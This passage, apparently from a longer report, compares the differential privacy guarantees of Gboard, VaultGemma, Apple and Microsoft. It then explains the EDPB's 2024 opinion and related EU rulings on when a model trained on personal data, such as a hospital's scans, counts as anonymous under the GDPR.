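VaultGemma has the smallest stated ε, but by this simple calculation Gboard gives a stronger guarantee to someone with one phone than VaultGemma gives to someone whose text fills five sequences. Gboard's guarantee doesn't depend on how many messages the person types on that phone.

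Ponomareva and colleagues quote Gboard's ε without a δ, but they also give a more precise figure, ρ = 0.81. This comes from zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence of every order α to ρα. A simple conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

One Google keyboard model has ε ≈ 6.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε ≈ 9.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By 2023, Google had launched about twenty more, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, that range corresponds to an ε of roughly 4.5 to 15.6, so some may fall in the weakest tier.

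Apple adds noise on each person's device, so people do not have to trust the company with their raw data. But the guarantee applies to each day separately. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues object that a person's data from different days is related, so treating the days as independent overstates the protection. Microsoft has described a unit between Apple's and Gboard's, with ε = 4 for everything a user contributes in six months.

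### When the law treats a model as personal data

Under the EU's GDPR, a model's legal status depends on whether someone could obtain information about identifiable people from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this question at Ireland's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case.

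A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including by people who were never meant to have access. A published model may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

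The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures that regulators should examine, but no single measure is decisive. Regulators should also look at how the developer selected and prepared the data, who reviewed the code, which attacks the developer tried and what the documentation shows. Passing tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the documentation does not show that the measures worked, the regulator may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

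France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, published guidance in July 2025 on how to assess whether a model falls under the GDPR. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people concerned. The case was not about AI models, but its reasoning might mean that a model is personal data for the hospital that holds the original scans but not for every outside user.

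Differential privacy alone is therefore not enough to make a model legally anonymous, but a small ε for each patient is strong evidence because it also covers attacks the hospital has not tested. The hospital would still have to translate ε into the risks regulators ask about. SYNTHIA notes that guidelines from bodies such as the European Medicines Agency refer to the risks of re-identification and inference, which the trade-off curve can bound directly.

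Training can be unlawful even if the resulting model is anonymous. The hospital needs a legal basis for using its patients' scans, and the GDPR has stricter rules for health data, which the EDPB's opinion does not analyse. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the result is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, but regulators can still act against the developer for the training.
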